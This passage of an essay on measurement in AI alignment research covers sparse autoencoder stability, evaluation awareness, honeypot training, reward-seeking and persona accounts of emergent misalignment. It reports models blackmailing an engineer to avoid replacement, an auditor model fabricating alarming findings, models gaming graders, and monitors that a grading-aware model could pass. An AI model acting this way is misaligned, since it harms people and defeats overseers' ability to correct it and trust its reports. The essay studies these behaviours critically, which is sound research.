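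Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the network uses. Many of the features that the autoencoders did not share had clear descriptions, so a single autoencoder probably misses many of them.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2. About 52% of the features in one autoencoder reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and only about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, and the unstable features more often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. As a group, they covered much the same part of the activation space in each autoencoder, just as two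 surveyors can map the same field using differently angled axes.

The most reproducible autoencoders, which used an older design, had 81% stable features but captured only 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the standard design. More training helped only up to a point.

Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee stable features either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already fairly close to that of the 500-million-token autoencoder, but only 2% of the features matched under a strict test, rising to 29% after 50 million.

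Researchers can't rely on how sensible the feature descriptions look, either. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained version of GPT-2 with random weights. An automatic method could still write high-scoring descriptions for many of the resulting features, even though few were stable.

Sparse autoencoders therefore only partly pass Regnault's test. Moseley's contemporaries could disagree about the atom and still accept his X-ray lines as data, but interpretability researchers disagree about whether a feature is a property of the network or of the autoencoder. Some have also lowered their ambitions. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes his team's move towards tasks it can test on current models. The stable features may still be good data, and researchers can now identify them by training several autoencoders.

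### The hope for a periodic table of features

In *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper on image networks, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues suggested that similar features might form in all networks. If this were true in the strongest sense, they wrote, one could imagine "a kind of 'periodic table of visual features'" observed across models. They had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in four networks with different designs, but they called this evidence anecdotal.

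Nobody has produced such a table, though two projects from 2026 come fairly close for language models. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one set of features for four models from different developers. The shared features captured 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activations as separate autoencoders did, and descriptions written for one model often worked for another. The researchers could also attach new models without changing the features. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar autoencoder, trained on four families of models, that left 13–15% of the variation unexplained in those models and 11% in a fifth.

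These results show that different models can share a set of features, but not that they would develop the same set independently. Ognev and colleagues claim only that the models can share features, and their training encourages sharing because the system must reconstruct each model's activations from the others' features. Researchers also choose in advance how many features the set will have. These sets have no gaps like those in Mendeleev's table, where an empty place suggested a missing element because the order came from the elements themselves.

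How similar two networks appear also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks that learn clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 can equal 2, use different circuits but follow the same abstract procedure. So a table of procedures might work even if a table of features does not. Simon and colleagues also describe evidence that larger and better networks have more similar representations, although the result depends on how researchers measure similarity.

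### Systems that keep changing

Developers replace their models every few months, so a regularity may not outlive the models in which someone found it. Olah and colleagues anticipated this problem, writing that if features were not universal, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

The worry that findings won't carry over to new models is more serious for particular features and circuits than for general laws. A description of one model's features may be useless for its successor, although shared sets of features could reduce the problem if they keep working across models. The formula for over-optimisation came from experiments on GPT-3 models in 2022, and later experiments on quite different models have supported at least its general form. Each new generation of models also lets researchers test old regularities on new cases,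 an opportunity chemists could not create with the elements.

The constants usually change between systems, which was also the trouble with the feedback formula in cybernetics. Alignment research is somewhat better off, because α and β vary smoothly with the size of the reward model, so researchers can use small models to predict the results for larger ones. But α and β also depend on the training data and the optimisation method, and nobody can yet calculate them for a new system without first measuring something similar.

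Changes in how people use AI could be a bigger problem than changes in the models. The experiments of 2022 and 2026 scored single answers to prompts, but developers increasingly train models for long, multi-step tasks. A law that holds for choosing among answers might also hold for choosing among plans, but these experiments did not test that.

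## Alignment research: does it have agreed measurements and bridging concepts?

Researchers can put very different AI models on a common scale of capability, but they have no such scale for alignment. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index by assuming that each model has a single level of capability *C*, and that each test has a difficulty *D* and a steepness α. A model's expected score on a test is then

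1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 160 and a steepness of 0.1. A model at level 150 should score about 27%, and a model at level 170 about 73%. Epoch fits all the levels and difficulties together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the AI company Anthropic, set a record of 174, up from 169. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals roughly four months of progress.

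A single number summarizes a model's capabilities reasonably well because a model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming too. Alignment researchers instead report how often a model blackmails someone, flatters a user or cheats on a task, and they have no agreed way to convert one of these rates into another.

### Construct validity and evaluation awareness

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is named for. Psychologists assess it partly by checking whether different tests of the same trait agree and whether a test mainly reflects some other trait. AI researchers often skip such checks. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

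Another problem for alignment tests is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed models in fictional companies where they could avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer. In one version, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the engineer in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test. The beliefs weren't assigned at random, so the figures don't prove that they caused the difference, but they make it risky to assume that a low rate in a test will hold outside it.

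Some critics would abandon general scores. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter argues that simple moral dilemmas are too unrealistic to predict what models do in use, and that this probably invalidates the first benchmarks of how models treat animals. It recommends measuring behaviour in particular, realistic contexts. This would probably predict behaviour in those contexts better, but researchers would still need to know which other contexts the results apply to.

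Developers increasingly use one AI model to audit another, and the auditor can also be unreliable. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded an auditor for finding worrying behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming results or to state conclusions it had not established. They got better audits by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including harmless models among the targets.

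### Training on the test

The clearest evidence that alignment tests can come apart is from Anthropic. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to reduce misbehaviour in three "honeypots", fictional situations that tempt a model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples:

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
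|---|---|---|
| none added | 0 | 22% |
| resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| the same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| more of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on situations like the honeypot test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The model trained to give advice did best on an older version of those audits, although its training was much less like the honeypots. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on imitation honeypots. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

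If the honeypots and the audits measured the same quantity, anything that improved one result should have improved the other. Training on the honeypots seems to have raised the honeypot score without a matching improvement in the audits, much as holding a thermometer's bulb raises the reading without warming the room. Alignment may consist of several traits that vary separately, or it may be one trait that the honeypots stop tracking once a model has been trained on them. The advice training slightly favours the second interpretation, because it improved both results. In either case, a developer who knows only the honeypot score cannot tell how the model will behave elsewhere.

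Other evidence suggests that alignment tests have something in common. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. They rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations, and results improved on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including on subjects the training didn't cover. But a model could also improve on many tests by getting better at recognising what graders reward.

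### What present tests can rule out

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has examined how much a developer can conclude from such evidence. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though representing evidence clearly is easier than having enough of it.

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's later claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of their training or safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. METR's agreement rested largely on capability, which researchers can measure better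 than alignment. That reason for reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

### Reward-seeking

A bridging concept is useful if it lets researchers use one kind of result to predict another. One candidate is reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. This concept could connect how developers train a model with how it behaves in tests and in use. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

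Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders prefer list comprehensions (a compact way to write Python code) and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is

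(use of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (use of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops).

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the user would have a negative gap. Teaching opposite preferences matters because reading about comprehensions might by itself make a model use them more.

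The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, stayed near zero. They then taught the models either that the grader rewarded honesty or that it rewarded finishing a task by any means. This belief affected the late version's honesty much more than the early version's. The results about coding style and honesty therefore agreed, as a good bridging concept requires.

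The method can't be checked against an independent value of reward-seeking, and thermometer makers faced the same circularity. Højmark and colleagues therefore tested models whose dispositions they knew roughly in advance. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat its graders had a gap of 86 points, against 33 for the original. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned cheating less thoroughly changed far less. The researchers also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right authority each time on short Python tasks. These models are useful fixed points, but a model deliberately trained to please one authority may differ from one that learned to do so by accident.

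In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not reproduce the main result. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect. But supporters of the concept would need to say beforehand how much training is enough, or no negative result could count against it.

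Researchers also disagree about what counts as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that researchers have defined the term too carelessly, and that similar motives are at least as plausible. For example, a model might want to avoid being changed by training and care about reward only for that purpose. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values reward for itself or as a means to something else. Their measurement can therefore be right about what a model does under a grader without showing what it would do in the absence of one.

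### How training selects traits

Researchers have also begun to describe how traits such as reward-seeking spread, with mathematics borrowed from evolutionary biology. Suppose *s* is the amount of some trait in an answer, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that

change in the average of *s* = covariance of ω and *s*,

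provided that the trait score of each answer stays the same. This is part of the equation that George Price published in 1970 for natural selection. If half of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step multiplies their probability by 1.1 and that of the others by 0.9, the covariance is 0.05 and flattery rises from 50% to 55%. The grader need not reward flattery for this to happen. It is enough if flattering answers tend to score well for some other reason.

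Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each training question came with a user's suggestion, but only correct answers earned a reward. When at least half the suggestions were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The equation's estimates closely matched the growth of this habit. The same equation applies to features inside a network, so researchers can use it to describe behaviour and internal activity in the same terms.

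However, the equation follows from the definitions, so no experiment could refute it, and researchers can calculate ω only after the training step. The equation therefore describes a change more than it predicts one. In the experiment on internal features, Soubki and colleagues also froze the part of the network where they measured the features. In ordinary training, the meaning of a feature can shift, which adds a second, hard-to-interpret term to the equation.

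A predictive theory would have to identify which traits a given kind of training will favour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. The aim is to give common ground to people who now argue mostly in words. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments. For example, guessing what the grader wants can help on every programming test, so varied training would favour it over a trick that works on only one.

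*Physics of RL* describes a toy model with a similar result, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if training is varied enough. On a log-log plot of initial frequency against training variety, the boundary between the runs where it dominates and those where it doesn't is almost a straight line, so the relationship is roughly a power law. If that held in large models, researchers could use smaller training runs to estimate where reward-seeking would start to dominate in a new one. A toy model is weak evidence that it does hold, but the claim is specific enough to test.

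### Personas and emergent misalignment

The other main candidate is the persona, a character that a model has learned to imitate. Researchers use it to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should rule over people, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared. The code was the same, so the model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would write it without a warning.

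OpenAI researchers looked for this character inside the network in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Using sparse autoencoders, they found a "toxic persona" feature that helped predict which models would become broadly misaligned. Strengthening it made a model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. In related work, researchers compare a model's internal activity on examples with and without a trait to look for a direction that represents it. Qureshi, summarising Owain Evans's research, likens the result to an internal dial for turning the trait up or down.

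In behavioural tests by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude misbehaved considerably more in one honeypot when the AI in the story had another name. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail. A large set of such stories, combined with documents about Claude's intended character, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the trained model still gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what it believed itself, which is some evidence against the idea that one character governs everything it does.

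The persona account also has trouble explaining how widely the effects of good training spread. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But the effects of training on insecure code spread widely in Betley's experiment, as did those of good training in OpenAI's study of beneficial traits. If the persona account can explain both broad and narrow effects after the fact, it explains too much, as the vortex atom theory did. Its supporters need a way to predict from the training data and the model which effect will occur.

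Betley now thinks that poor concepts are part of the difficulty. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing models in terms of computations that influence their actions in particular contexts and that training can strengthen or weaken. This would fit narrow effects better than describing a model as a single character. But unless researchers can identify the same pattern in different models, the proposal could give them new terms without leading to a law.

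### Linking behaviour to internal structure

Research on behaviour and research on internal representations are still largely separate. Researchers can count a model's lies without knowing what produced them, or describe an internal feature without knowing how much it matters in practice. The toxic persona result is probably the best link between the two so far, but it relies on sparse autoencoders, whose features are only partly stable.

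A quantitative prediction would make a stronger link. Researchers might find a model's internal representation of its grader's preferences and calculate how much suppressing it should shrink the grader gap. In the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, for instance, they might predict a fall from 86 points to about 40. If the gap stayed at 86, they would have misidentified the representation or misunderstood the gap. The link would be more convincing still if a relation measured in one developer's models correctly predicted the result in another's. If every model needed a new constant, the relation would have the same problem that feedback had in cybernetics.

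Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, suggest where a more general link might come from. Two networks can do equally well on their training data but work in different ways inside, and so behave differently in new situations. They use a result about Bayesian inference, a method of weighing hypotheses by probability, in which the favoured solution after *n* examples is roughly the one with the lowest

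*n* × loss + λ × ln *n*,

where λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose an aligned solution has a loss lower by 0.01 than a misaligned one, but a λ higher by 10. The simpler, misaligned solution is then favoured until *n* reaches about 9,100. Perfectly correct data would not prevent this if there were too little of it. Real networks do not learn by exact Bayesian inference, so the formula is at best a guide to what developers should expect.

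In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values, and a researcher who knew only about the alignment training could not have predicted which values each would adopt.

### Whether working safeguards matter more

Some people think alignment needs reliable safeguards more than a unified theory. Engineers improved steam engines for decades while most physicists still thought heat was a fluid. Similarly, requiring a person to approve any deletion of a company's data can work whether a model is honest, reward-seeking or confused, and a developer can adopt this rule today. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge related objections that a deep theory of how networks generalise may be unnecessary for alignment or too difficult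 to develop. They reply that nobody should expect to handle a powerful and dangerous technology safely with only a shallow, empirical understanding of it.

That reply is stronger for safeguards that depend on a model's motives than for those that do not. Locking a database takes little theory, but a monitor for deception has to recognise it, and a model that behaves well only when it expects to be graded could pass every trial of the monitor. Future models are a further difficulty. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says the organisation now prioritises studying how scheming might arise over testing for it, because tests of present models cannot show what the next generation will do.

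It seems right to put safeguards first when deciding what to do with a model this year. But METR's doubts in October were partly about whether Anthropic's monitoring worked, and adding more monitors of the same kind cannot settle such doubts. Developers need a measurement of misbehaviour that does not depend on the monitor, which requires at least a partial theory of what they are measuring.
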